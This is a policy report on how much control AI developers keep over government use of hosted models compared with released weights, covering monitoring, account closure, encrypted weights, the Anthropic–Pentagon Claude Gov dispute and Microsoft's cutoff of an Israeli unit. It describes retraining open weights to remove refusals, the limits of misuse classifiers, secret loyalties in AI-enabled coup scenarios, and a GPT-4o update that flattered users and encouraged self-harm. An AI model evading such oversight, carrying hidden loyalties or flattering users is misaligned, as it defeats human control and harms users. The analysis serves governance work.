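# What control an AI developer keeps over hosted models and loses over released weights

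## What weights, hosting and leverage are

An AI model is software that has learned from examples how to produce text, images or computer code, and its weights are the file of numbers that holds what it learned. The company that trained the model, its developer, can keep the weights on computers it controls and let customers send requests to the model. It can also publish the weights, which lets anyone with enough hardware run the model without asking. A developer that keeps the weights can watch how customers use the model, close their accounts, change the model and withdraw it. It loses most of those powers if it publishes the weights or someone steals them. The difference matters most when the customer is a government that uses AI for policing, surveillance or war, because the developer may be one of the few outside parties with any means of stopping that use.

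### Weights and the machines that run them

Most current models are neural networks, in which layers of simple processing units pass numbers to one another. A weight is the strength of the connection between two units. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the developer trains the network by feeding it an immense amount of data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. The first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The finished weights are stored in a file, which an employee, a customer or a thief can copy like any other.

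Using the finished model, which engineers call inference, is far cheaper than training it. The host, meaning the organisation whose computers run the model, loads the weights into the memory of a set of chips and passes each request through the network. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released for download in 2024, has 405 billion weights. They fill 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, or 405 gigabytes at one byte each, with some loss of precision. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) priced the hardware in early 2025. An Nvidia H100 chip held 80 gigabytes and cost about $25,000, so the two-byte version needed at least eleven chips, and twelve to handle the longest inputs it accepts. Twelve chips cost about $300,000 before servers, electricity and staff. The model and the prices are both old, and a ministry with thousands of officials online at once would need many such sets.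 Still, possessing the weights matters so much because it lets someone run a model for hundreds of thousands of dollars without spending the hundreds of millions needed to train it.

However, having a model's weights does not guarantee being able to run it. Irene Solaiman, head of global policy at Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, distinguished available models from accessible ones in the talk *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* (2025). A university laboratory can download a very large model but lack the hardware to run it. National governments rarely lack the money, but they may lack chips and competent engineers.

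Many customers never hold the weights. They use the model through an app or an API, which is a connection that lets their software send requests to a model on someone else's computers. A model that customers use either way is a hosted model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download.

### One request by two routes

An official in an interior ministry might paste forty police reports from a week of protests into an AI model and ask which names appear in more than one. In the first arrangement, the ministry rents a model that the developer itself hosts.

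1. The ministry's software sends the reports over the internet with a key, a string of characters that identifies the account. The developer's servers check the key. They can block the request at this point if the developer has closed the account, if the ministry has used up its quota, or if its approval does not cover police work.
2. A filter, often a smaller model, reads the incoming text for signs of forbidden use. It can block the request or flag it for a human reviewer.
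3. The developer's software may add standing instructions of its own, and it selects the version of the model that will answer. The developer can alter either, and the official might see no difference on the screen.
4. The model works out a reply. If training has taught it to refuse requests of this kind, the refusal happens now.
5. A second filter reads the reply and can block it or cut part of it.
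6. The reply goes back to the ministry. The developer's servers can store the reports, the question, the answer, the account and the time.

AI systems commonly filter inputs and outputs. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that an API also lets a developer check customers' identities, monitor for misuse and enforce usage policies. A given developer may do less than an API allows. A contract may limit what the developer logs, and a filter that looks for bomb recipes may not flag a list of protesters.

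Now suppose the ministry downloads an open-weight model and installs it on its own servers. The same forty reports no longer leave the country. The ministry issues any access key and writes the standing instructions. The developer may have published filters along with the weights, but the ministry's engineers decide whether to switch them on, and Casper and colleagues call such external tools trivial to disable. The model may still refuse some requests, because training built refusal into the weights, but the engineers can train it further until it stops refusing. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models already exist that were retrained specifically to remove safeguards. The ministry keeps any logs, so the developer does not learn what the official asked and may not know that the ministry uses its model.

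Running open weights on rented hardware falls between the two routes. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that a customer can do this on a general cloud service or on a platform that specialises in hosting models. By default, the developer sees nothing in either case. But a specialised platform knows which models its customers run, so the developer might persuade it to do some monitoring.

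### Structured access and the gradient of release

Around 2020, AI researchers were debating "publication norms", meaning which models, code and methods a laboratory should share. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argued that the debate had overlooked another option. A model is information that people can copy, but it is also a tool that they can use without having a copy, so a developer can let people use a model without giving them one. Shevlane called this structured access and took OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users reached through an API, as an early example.

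Shevlane's case against relying on secrecy alone rested partly on DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft. Its developers worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the code it needed to produce text. Users who found substitute code online could run the full chatbot, while the rest could not use it at all. Withholding information could not separate good uses from bad ones, whereas a hosted service can set rules, watch for breaches and shut out users who commit them. Shevlane added that a service also needs controls against modifying or reproducing the model, since a user who can do either can escape the rules. He thought software running on the customer's own machines could in principle have both kinds of control, through expiring licence keys or encrypted weights, but he described the effort as an uphill struggle.

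A year later, Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, replaced the choice between open and closed with six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access through an interface, access through a cloud service or API, downloadable, and fully open with training data and code included. With API access, a developer can track users and limit their queries. Downloadable models are hard to track, and their users can more easily remove safety controls. A model can also become more open against its developer's will. Stability AI first hosted its image generator Stable Diffusion and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after twelve days. More recent proposals, such as *Beyond the Binary* (2026), turn the gradient into a decision rule under which developers release a model openly if testing shows that to be safe and otherwise defer release.

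This literature mostly concerns misuse by members of the public and the market power of large companies. Shevlane mentions governments near the end of his chapter, where he remarks that structured access could deny AI to those that want it for political repression. Whether it could do so in practice depends on what a developer can do to a government that has an army.

### Levers, leverage and rights

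A developer that hosts its model has four levers over a customer.

The developer can review use through logs, automatic screening and human checks. Review takes nothing away from the customer, but without it the developer would have little idea when to use its other controls. It can close single accounts, which takes effect immediately, or cut off access for everyone. AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shut off all access to two models in 2026 after a restriction on foreign nationals. The developer can also change the model by training it to refuse more, adding a filter or going back to an earlier version. In April 2025 outside evaluators found that an update of OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. The developer can also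 retire the model or withhold the next one.

If a ministry has its own copy of the weights, the developer's only leverage is to withhold future versions. The ministry can keep running the version it obtained, and nobody can recall it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the spread of risk from released weights as irreversible. Withholding future versions hurts the ministry only to the extent that the next model is better than what it already has or can get elsewhere.

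A lever is one specific thing the developer can do, and leverage is how much the prospect of it changes what the customer does. If the interior ministry can switch its software to a rival's API within days, closing its account would only be a nuisance, and threatening to close it would change nothing. If the ministry has built its case files and border checks around one model, with no tested replacement, a hint of closure may be enough to change what it does. Leverage therefore grows with what the government would lose, how long it would need to find a substitute, and how seriously it takes the threat. Leverage also tends to run out with use, because once the developer has closed the account, the government has less reason to please it and a strong reason to find another supplier.

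A developer can also have the contractual right to shut off a model without the technical power to do it, or the power without the right. In a sealed deployment, a closed model runs inside a government network that the developer cannot reach. The contract may let the developer end the service for any breach of its usage policy, but if the government ignores the notice, the model keeps running and the developer's remedy is to sue, perhaps in that government's own courts. Licences for open weights have the same weakness. Kapoor and colleagues observe that restrictions on use are hard to enforce and easy for malicious actors to ignore. Conversely, a developer that hosts a model may have promised a government three years of uninterrupted service. It can still cut off access within a minute, though it then owes whatever a court awards. An assessor has to check the contract for the right and the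 way the system runs for the power, because neither is good evidence of the other.

### Sight and the power to cut off

The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) set out a theory of this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence*, before anyone applied it to AI. They observed that global networks for money and information tend to concentrate. Businesses join the network that others already use, so a few hubs end up with most of the connections and become hard to avoid. One such hub is SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to arrange transfers. Whoever controls a hub can learn what others are doing from the traffic that passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and can limit or penalise their use of it, or shut them out entirely (the "chokepoint effect").

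Hosting a model gives the developer much the same two advantages. It can see what customers do by reviewing their usage, and it can cut them off by closing accounts or retiring the model. The theory needs some adjustment, though, because Farrell and Newman gave both advantages to states with legal authority over a hub, and treated the firms that run hubs as bodies a state can compel to act. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defined weaponized interdependence more broadly, so that any "actor" may exploit its place in a network, which would include a developer. Farrell and Newman's version is still relevant because the state where the developer is based may use the same two advantages for its own purposes.

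One effect can occur without the other. According to Farrell and Newman, the United States could both collect information and cut others off in financial messaging, as long as its allies agreed. On the internet it could collect information but lacked the domestic institutions to demand that other states be disconnected. Similarly, a developer that has agreed not to read a ministry's requests can still cut off its access if the developer controls the servers.

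Any one developer may not be a hub in the full sense. In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), Hrant Kostanyan put three providers' share of production API use among US enterprises at roughly 88%. Kostanyan works for Reflection, which builds open-weight models and benefits from worry about concentration, and the figure covers American businesses, not governments. Even if the figure is right, a customer of one provider can turn to the other two. Farrell and Newman exclude from their account goods that have many suppliers and need no shared network. A government's reliance on one model may be closer to what they call bilateral dependence, where a buyer is exposed because it has no ready substitute. If so, the government is exposed only until it has one.

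### Rulers and the people who could refuse

This is more than a question of procurement because rulers' need for other people to carry out their orders has long limited their power. Soldiers can decline to fire on a crowd, and an official can stall or talk to a journalist. A ruler who expects enough resistance may never give the order.

Seizing power has required the cooperation of many people, each of whom could refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, that advanced AI could remove this limit. In the first of their three scenarios, military or government leaders replace human personnel with AI systems loyal to them alone. Because these systems would do the same work without refusing, a very small group could stage a coup, even in an established democracy.

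The argument is about AI far more capable than a tool that reads police reports, and people would still have to arrest anyone on the tool's list of names. But replacing even some of the people involved weakens the check they provide. A clerk can read forty reports a week, but reading forty thousand would take a large office, where anyone might have objected or leaked. If a hosted model reads the reports instead, the developer can do some of what the office staff could have done, because it can see the request and decline it.

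It is a weaker check. The people in an office or a regiment each decide separately, while a company has one management, which a government can court or threaten. The developer also sees only text, which may not show what the ministry will do with the names. And the company itself may be the danger. In the other two scenarios that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe, the leaders of an AI project build secret loyalties into the systems it supplies, or insiders keep the strongest capabilities for themselves. One of their remedies is for governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. That protects a state from a disloyal supplier, but it also weakens any single supplier's ability to restrain a bad ruler.

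Another objection concerns legitimacy. Kapoor and colleagues complain that developers of closed models decide unilaterally what behaviour is acceptable, and they see it as a benefit of open weights that others can decide differently. Shevlane anticipated this complaint and replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access. He also doubted that wide distribution would help the weak, noting that the police keep the power to arrest even when handcuffs become widely available. This second reply holds up well for surveillance tools, which are most useful to whoever already has the police and the data. The first reply helps little when the customer is the government, because it would return the decision to the ruler whom the developer might have refused.

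### Five questions for any government

How much a developer's refusal would matter varies by government and often by ministry. It depends mostly on the answers to five questions.

1. Who holds the weights, and whose machines run the model?
2. What can the developer see of the government's use, and what can it stop, change or retire?
3. Which of those powers would survive if the weights left the developer's control?
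4. Who can command the developer, or punish it for refusing?
5. How long could the government manage without the model?

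## Finding out who holds the weights and runs the machines

An announcement that a government has adopted an AI model seldom makes clear where the model runs. Officials may be using the developer's app, or a copy may be running on a military network that the developer's engineers cannot access. An assessor therefore has to find out which arrangement is in place before asking what the company might do.

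### Five arrangements

The simplest arrangement is the developer's own API, where all four of the developer's levers work, but even here the account may not be in the government's name. US defence contractors sell the government products with Claude built in, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), a ruling in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the US military. If such a product calls the developer's API, the developer sees a contractor's requests and may have to work out which agency is behind them.

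Governments that already keep their files with a cloud company can often rent a model there too. The developer gives the weights to the cloud company, whose staff load them, run them and bill the customer. The developer then needs the cloud company's cooperation for almost everything. It sees requests only if the cloud company passes them on, and its filters work only if the cloud company runs them. To cut off a ministry, the developer has to ask the cloud company, which may earn far more from that government than from the developer.

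In a sealed deployment, the customer or its contractor runs the machines. The model retains any refusals it learned in training, but the developer cannot access the network to add or remove any. The developer can train and offer a better version, but the customer decides whether to install it.

A developer could also put encrypted weights on the customer's own hardware, so that the customer can use the model but not read or copy the weights. Finally, it can publish the weights for anyone to download, as in the example of the interior ministry and its police reports.

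| Arrangement | Who runs the machines | Can the developer see requests? | Can it block one? | Can it change the model? | Can it stop the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API | The developer | Yes, unless the contract limits logging | Yes | Yes | Yes, within minutes |
| Cloud company serves the model | The cloud company | Only what the cloud company passes on | Only with filters that the cloud company runs | Yes, with the cloud company's help | Yes, with the cloud company's help |
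| Sealed deployment | The customer or its contractor | No | No, apart from refusals trained in beforehand | No, it can only offer a new version | No |
| Encrypted weights on the customer's hardware | The customer | Only if the software sends logs out | Only with filters locked into the software | No, but it can refuse keys for an old version | Only if the keys expire |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone | No | No, and the customer can train refusals away | No | No |

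The rows are ordered by how far the weights are from the developer, and the developer's control mostly falls as that distance grows. Encrypted weights are a partial exception, because a developer that issues short-lived keys could have more control over a server in a ministry's basement than over a sealed copy in a contractor's data centre.

Parties other than the developer can also cut off access to a model. When President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude in February 2026, the General Services Administration, which buys services for the rest of the government, announced that it would suspend every Anthropic model on its USAi platform. The Office of Personnel Management blocked its staff's access. Neither agency needed Anthropic's help, because anyone who runs part of the connection between an official and the model can block it.

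### Running weights that the customer cannot read

Shevlane's idea of running an encrypted model on the customer's own machines was largely a proposal in 2022. Chip makers now sell hardware for this, such as Nvidia's H100, and call it confidential computing.

The developer encrypts the weights before shipping them. The customer's server has a protected area that neither the rest of the machine nor an administrator who knows every password can read. When the server starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software in the protected area and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The server sends the signed fingerprint to the developer. If it matches software that the developer has approved, the developer sends back the key to the weights, encrypted so that only the protected area can decrypt it. The server then decrypts the weights inside the area, and the model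 answers requests as usual. Engineers call the check on the fingerprint remote attestation.

This would leave the developer with some control. The customer could not retrain the model to stop refusing, copy it to other machines, or pass it to an ally's police. The approved software could include a filter. If the customer removed the filter, the software's fingerprint would change, and the customer would get no key the next time the server started.

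Whether the developer could stop the model depends on how it issues keys. If it issued a permanent key, it would have no more power to stop the model than in a sealed deployment. If the software required a new key every week, the developer could stop the model by not issuing the next one. If the server needed a key only at startup, a customer who expected to be cut off would keep the server running.

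It is harder for the developer to see the requests sent to the model. The approved software could send logs to the developer, but few security ministries would let those logs leave their premises. Vendors mostly sell confidential computing for the opposite purpose, to hide a customer's data from whoever runs the machines.

The scheme's weak point is that the customer has the hardware. A state with a good laboratory can open the case, tap the wiring between processor and memory, and try to extract the secrets. Researchers have broken several protected areas this way. The scheme also relies on the signature of a manufacturer that must answer to its own government. On a network with no outside connection, somebody would have to carry fingerprints and keys in and out by hand.

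An ordinary ministry might accept all this to get a better model. An army probably would not accept expiring keys, because a company could stop the model in the middle of a war by withholding a key.

### Claude Gov on US defence networks

The best public evidence about a sealed deployment comes from the lawsuit between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In early 2026 the department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to lift two restrictions on the use of Claude. Anthropic sued, and one of the main factual questions was what the company could do to a model on a military network. Judge Rita Lin ruled on that question on 27 August 2026.

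US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the department began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic's part in deployment ended once it had provided the model to the department or a main contractor. The court found that after this the company could not "access, alter, or shut down" the model or see the department's prompts. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, supplied many of these facts in a written declaration. The news site AIChief reported that he described the system as "air-gapped", meaning cut off from outside networks, and run by a third-party contractor.

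The deployed model was static, so its weights did not change after installation. Anthropic cannot patch Claude as makers of ordinary software patch a program, and has to train a new model to replace the old one completely. Before a new model goes into use, the department and outside cloud providers test it with prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behaviour with baseline results and human answers. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises this evaluation and only responds to the department's feedback and requests.

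The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection, and the government version, Claude Gov, had less of each outside layer. The first layer is training that makes the model follow human values and intentions more reliably. The second is safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, all that remained of these safeguards was a monitor that recorded a risk score for each prompt. The monitor could not intervene, and Anthropic could not read the scores. If an analyst had spent a month building profiles of American protesters, the scores might have risen without anyone at Anthropic knowing.

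The third layer is the usage policy. The department's version allowed work that the commercial policy did not, including foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, the two restrictions in dispute. The court called this policy "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

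In one episode from the case, an Anthropic executive questioned a software vendor about the use of Claude in a military operation, and the department held the question against the company. Anthropic would have had less need to ask if it could have read the prompts.

### The Pentagon's claim about a remote switch

The Pentagon had described the same system differently. In a memorandum of 2 March 2026, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation if it felt that the department had crossed the company's red lines. He warned that Claude could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". In a declaration of 17 March, he wrote that the company's leaders were reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an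 operation.

A week later Michael filed another declaration, which omitted this claim and discussed only the risks of model updates. Anthropic continued to deny having any such power, and in April it told an appeals court in Washington, in a filing that Newsday covered, that it could not manipulate Claude on classified military networks. Axios' *Anthropic* summarised the company's position as no visibility, no technical ability and no "kill switch" after deployment.

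The government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". Judge Lin understood them to have conceded that the risk of interference during an operation was "entirely unfounded". By then the lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might hide changes in future versions. A federal appeals court that upheld a separate designation in September also pointed to possible changes in Claude's design (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

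The technical facts come mostly from two Anthropic executives, whose company needed to show that it had no control. But the department was about as good a check on their account as an outsider could hope for, because it controlled access to its own networks and had every reason to prove them wrong, and it offered no evidence against them. Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, followed the July hearing live and reported that the government's own lawyer said a model update has to be installed on the department's system. The facts cover only the national security systems at issue in the case, not every office where a US official uses Claude.

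Michael's fear would have made sense under a different arrangement. If the military had used Anthropic's own API, the company could have closed the account within minutes. If the weights had been encrypted and required a new key each week, Anthropic could have withheld the next key, and Claude would have stopped working.

A customer with a sealed copy may still need people who know the model. When the Pentagon announced that it would phase Claude out over six months, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered to keep supplying models with "continuing support from our engineers" for as long as the transition took, according to The Washington Times (2026). A developer can withdraw this help. The model would keep running, but new faults might take longer to fix.

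### The terms OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks on 27 February 2026 and published an account of it the next day, *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The account describes a cloud-only deployment, with no models on "edge devices", meaning computers in the field such as one aboard a drone. OpenAI runs the safeguards around the model, which it calls the safety stack, and keeps "full discretion" over them. They include classifiers, which label requests or answers as acceptable or unacceptable, and OpenAI can update these. The company expects this to let it verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government's users, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop".

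If that account is accurate, OpenAI kept much of what Anthropic had given up. OpenAI wrote that other laboratories had reduced their safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies, and the court's findings on Claude Gov support that claim. Amodei called OpenAI's promised safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked to The Information. The two companies were competing for the same customer, and neither had shown outsiders what happens on the servers.

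Knowing that a model runs in a cloud doesn't establish who runs the machines or what the developer can see. Outside cloud providers also helped deploy Claude Gov, and Anthropic could see nothing of that deployment. A cloud can be a group of data centres that a contractor runs for the military inside the military's own security perimeter. To judge OpenAI's position, an assessor would need to know whether the classifiers' results reach OpenAI's staff, whether the Pentagon must approve an update before it takes effect, and whether a cleared researcher who objects to a use can block it or only report it.

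OpenAI also argues that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons, because those would need a model on the device. That is a good argument about a drone that has lost its radio link, but a drone with a working link could in principle take instructions from a data centre.

The rest of OpenAI's protection is contractual. The Pentagon may use the system for "all lawful purposes". The ban on directing autonomous weapons applies where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Wording added on 2 March rules out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data that the government buys. The military's intelligence agencies would need a new agreement to use the service. OpenAI could terminate the contract if the government broke these terms, but it would first have to detect the breach, so its access to the classifiers matters more than the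 wording.

Google made a deal for classified work in late April 2026, and its terms are known mainly from reporting by The Information. Google allowed "all lawful use" of its Gemini models, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). It also agreed to "assist in adjusting its AI safety settings and filters" when the government asks, in wording quoted by 9to5Google. Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", a phrase that also appears in eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*.

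Google's staff are therefore involved, but the customer can tell them what to change. Google still says that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, described the contract as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Fortune (2026) reported that he told his followers on X he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal.

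Google and OpenAI publicly claim to have the same red lines, but they differ in who decides how strict the filters are. Under the reported terms, Google may have the technical means to block a request but has promised to set its filters as the government wishes. With Claude Gov, Anthropic had a contractual right to object but no means of blocking anything. OpenAI claims to have both the right and the means. A developer's promise to keep or loosen a filter means little if someone else can switch it off, so an assessor would still have to find out whose employees operate the classified machines that run Gemini and OpenAI's models.

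### Mistaking a clause for a switch

The typical error in judging a developer's power is to mistake a contractual restriction on using a model for the technical ability to block that use. The Pentagon made this error about Anthropic. In his memorandum, Michael treated the company's restrictive terms as an attempt to gain an "operational veto", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly accused it of trying to seize one. Michael also wrote that Anthropic had demanded an approval role in operational decisions. He later traced this to a meeting in December 2025 at which, by his account, the company's leaders said that the department would have to call them for permission to make an exception to a red line. Such a requirement would not stop an officer from going ahead without calling.

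People who hope a developer will restrain a government can make the same error. They read that a usage policy forbids mass surveillance and assume the surveillance would stop if the company objected. On Claude Gov, the ban might have given Anthropic grounds to sue or to refuse the next contract, but only if it learned of a breach, and it had no technical way to detect one.

Some practical questions usually expose the error:

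- Whose employees can log in to the machines that run the model?
- Does any record of a request leave the customer's network, and can the developer open it?
- When a filter flags a request, does the request stop, and who can change the filter's settings?
- Who installs a new version, and can they decline it?
- What does the model need from the developer in order to be running next month? A decryption key would count, and so would an engineer on site, but a promise to obey the usage policy would not.
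- If the developer sent a termination letter tonight, what would an official see on the screen tomorrow morning?

The last question is often the quickest to answer. The official could get an error message on the developer's own API, while on Claude Gov the model would have kept answering as it did the day before, and the letter would have gone to a lawyer.

An assessor can answer few of these questions from a contract. Network diagrams, security approvals and testimony from the engineers who installed the system are better evidence. A company's announcement is weaker evidence, especially if the company is defending a deal. An assessor can rely more on a technical fact when two parties with opposite interests agree on it, as Anthropic and the Pentagon eventually did.

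The answers can also differ between offices of one government. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic had to work with outside partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency. In the same year the Pentagon was running Claude Gov, where Anthropic could not see the prompts. An assessor who asked only whether Anthropic could cut off "the US government" from Claude would have got the wrong answer for one of them.

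## Reviewing how a model is used and closing accounts

A developer that serves a model through its own API could store and read everything a ministry sends. In practice, nobody reads most of the traffic. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week, so software screens the traffic first and employees see a small fraction of what it flags. Decisions the developer made long before, starting with what to store, determine whether it ever learns that a police force is using its model to track protesters.

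### From a request to a closed account

The developer's servers can record the text of each request and reply, along with metadata such as the account, time, network address and payment method. Customers worry most about the text, so companies tend to delete it sooner than metadata. In 2025 OpenAI's standard API terms let it keep text for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and Anthropic's terms let it keep flagged exchanges for up to two years. Companies often revise these terms, so an assessor needs the current version and the customer's own contract.

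The retention period limits how far back an investigator can look. Suppose a newspaper reports in August that a ministry began profiling activists in March. A developer that keeps content for 30 days could read what the ministry sent in the past month. It would have only metadata from March, which might show that the ministry's use rose tenfold but not why.

Classifiers score requests as they arrive. Their main difficulty is that misuse is rare, so false alarms can far outnumber correct flags. A developer might handle ten million requests a day, of which a hundred come from an office compiling lists of dissidents. A classifier that catches 90 of those and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest would flag about 10,090 requests a day. Fewer than one in a hundred of the flagged requests would come from that office. If each took five minutes to read, the developer would need about a hundred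 people reading them full time.

Investigators therefore look for patterns across many requests or accounts before they read closely. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst. One such prompt looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts look suspicious. Looking for patterns works less well when the user is a government ministry, because an office that processes police reports is expected to send nearly the same prompt thousands of times, and a list of burglary suspects looks much like a list of protesters.

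Next, the developer has to work out who is behind the account. Anthropic has done this using network addresses, shared payment methods and the timing of requests, and in one case it traced accounts to individual researchers at a Chinese company. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes vetting organisations before they can use the most capable models and keeping a log that ties each use to an accountable party. That would help against impostors, but when a ministry has signed a contract in its own name, the developer already knows who the customer is and needs to find out only what the model is being used for.

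A member of a safety team can usually ban a fake account without asking anyone senior. Closing a government's account can lead to a lawsuit or political retaliation, so lawyers and executives are likely to make that decision. They will want stronger evidence than a classifier's score.

The developer can slow an account down, suspend it while it investigates, or terminate it. If the account is suspended, an official in the middle of a chat gets an error at the next message. An AI agent, which is a model that carries out a long task by itself, might stop with only half of a tax register updated. The customer also loses access to files and customised versions of the model stored on the developer's servers. But it keeps every answer it has already saved, so if the model produced a list of names yesterday, closing the account today doesn't protect the people on it.

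### Contracts that remove the logs

Under a zero-retention contract, the developer's servers process a request, return the reply and discard both. Hospitals, banks and law firms have good reasons to want this. Classifiers can still run while the request passes through, and the developer may keep their scores. But an investigator cannot tell from a score alone whether an official was asking about a burglary ring or a protest march, and if allegations surface six months later, the investigator will have no text to review.

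A developer that grants an exemption from its usage policy may still hold the logs, but it has agreed to allow some of what they show. For example, the Pentagon's version of Anthropic's policy permitted foreign intelligence analysis, so even a reviewer who could read the prompts would have had no reason to report an analyst for profiling a foreign official. The reviewer would instead have had to judge whether each target was foreign, perhaps from only a name.

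A developer's employees need a security clearance to read classified requests, and secrecy rules may also forbid them to tell head office what they see. Microsoft said in 2026 that it would review how it oversees security clearances in some places, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026).

All of these terms take effect before anyone has done anything wrong, so the people who later decide what to do about an account may have no evidence.

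### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

A host's own privacy promises can put it in the same position. Microsoft sells the Israeli defence ministry Azure cloud storage and AI services, including translation. In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military used Azure to compile phone calls and text messages gathered through mass surveillance, according to Value the Markets' *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products*. The military then checked this intelligence against its own AI systems for choosing targets.

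Microsoft (2025) published the results of a first review on 15 May. The company and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents, and found no evidence that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. Microsoft also acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

On 6 August The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was storing the calls of Palestinian civilians on Azure. Microsoft opened a second review nine days later and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to run it. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's report and had disabled specific storage and AI subscriptions.

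Microsoft had not opened the customer's files, because it had promised customers that it would not do so in this kind of investigation. It searched its own financial statements, internal documents and messages, and found evidence to support the accusation, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft presumably held many of the same records in May, but it did not know where to look until it received what it called "additional and precise allegations".

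Outside reporters found the use. Smith thanked The Guardian and acknowledged that some of its sources had information Microsoft could not access. IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* credits journalism and the legal review that followed, rather than criticism from staff. The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* gives more weight to pressure from employees and investors. Both accounts can be true, since concern among employees helped bring about the review in May but that review found nothing.

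At least seven months passed between the AP's report and the cut-off. The use had probably gone on for much longer, since the AP found that the military's use of Microsoft products rose sharply after the Hamas attack of October 2023.

The unit, known as Unit 8200, also had time to prepare, because Microsoft disabled the subscriptions about seven weeks after The Guardian's report. Within days of the report, the unit appears to have moved its store of calls, which held as much as 8,000 terabytes, out of the Netherlands, according to the Irish Examiner. Moving that much data in a week would take a steady connection of about 106 gigabits a second, which is not a lot for a large data centre. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. CBS News noted that neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered the newspaper's request for comment, so it is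 unclear whether Amazon became the new supplier.

Microsoft showed that a company will sometimes shut off a military customer, even one it has worked with for years. Lawfare took the episode as evidence that private companies now have "kill switches" they can use to limit a state's surveillance. But Microsoft shut off the services after the customer had apparently removed the data, and it has published nothing showing that the surveillance stopped. The unit may have lost some weeks of work and a convenient set of tools.

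Microsoft closed the inquiry in 2026 without anyone examining the contents of the military's data, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation*. It promised stronger checks before it signs contracts with national security customers. Those checks make sense if the company won't look at content later, though a customer's plans can change after signing.

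The cut-off may also have unintentionally complicated the US prosecution of Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a man from Gaza accused of taking part in the October 2023 attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* (October 2026). Al-Muhtadi had asked the court to halt the authentication of six recordings prosecutors were using as evidence. The report comes from a small outlet, but the problem is plausible because a security agency may use the same system for work an outsider would condemn and work that outsider would support.

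### Operators who come back

Developers have more freedom to investigate users who have no contract and hide who they are. On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind two influence campaigns, which it calls "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines" in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. One was Russian and the other Iranian. OpenAI does not offer its models in Russia, so the Russian operators connected through services that disguise a user's location, as Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

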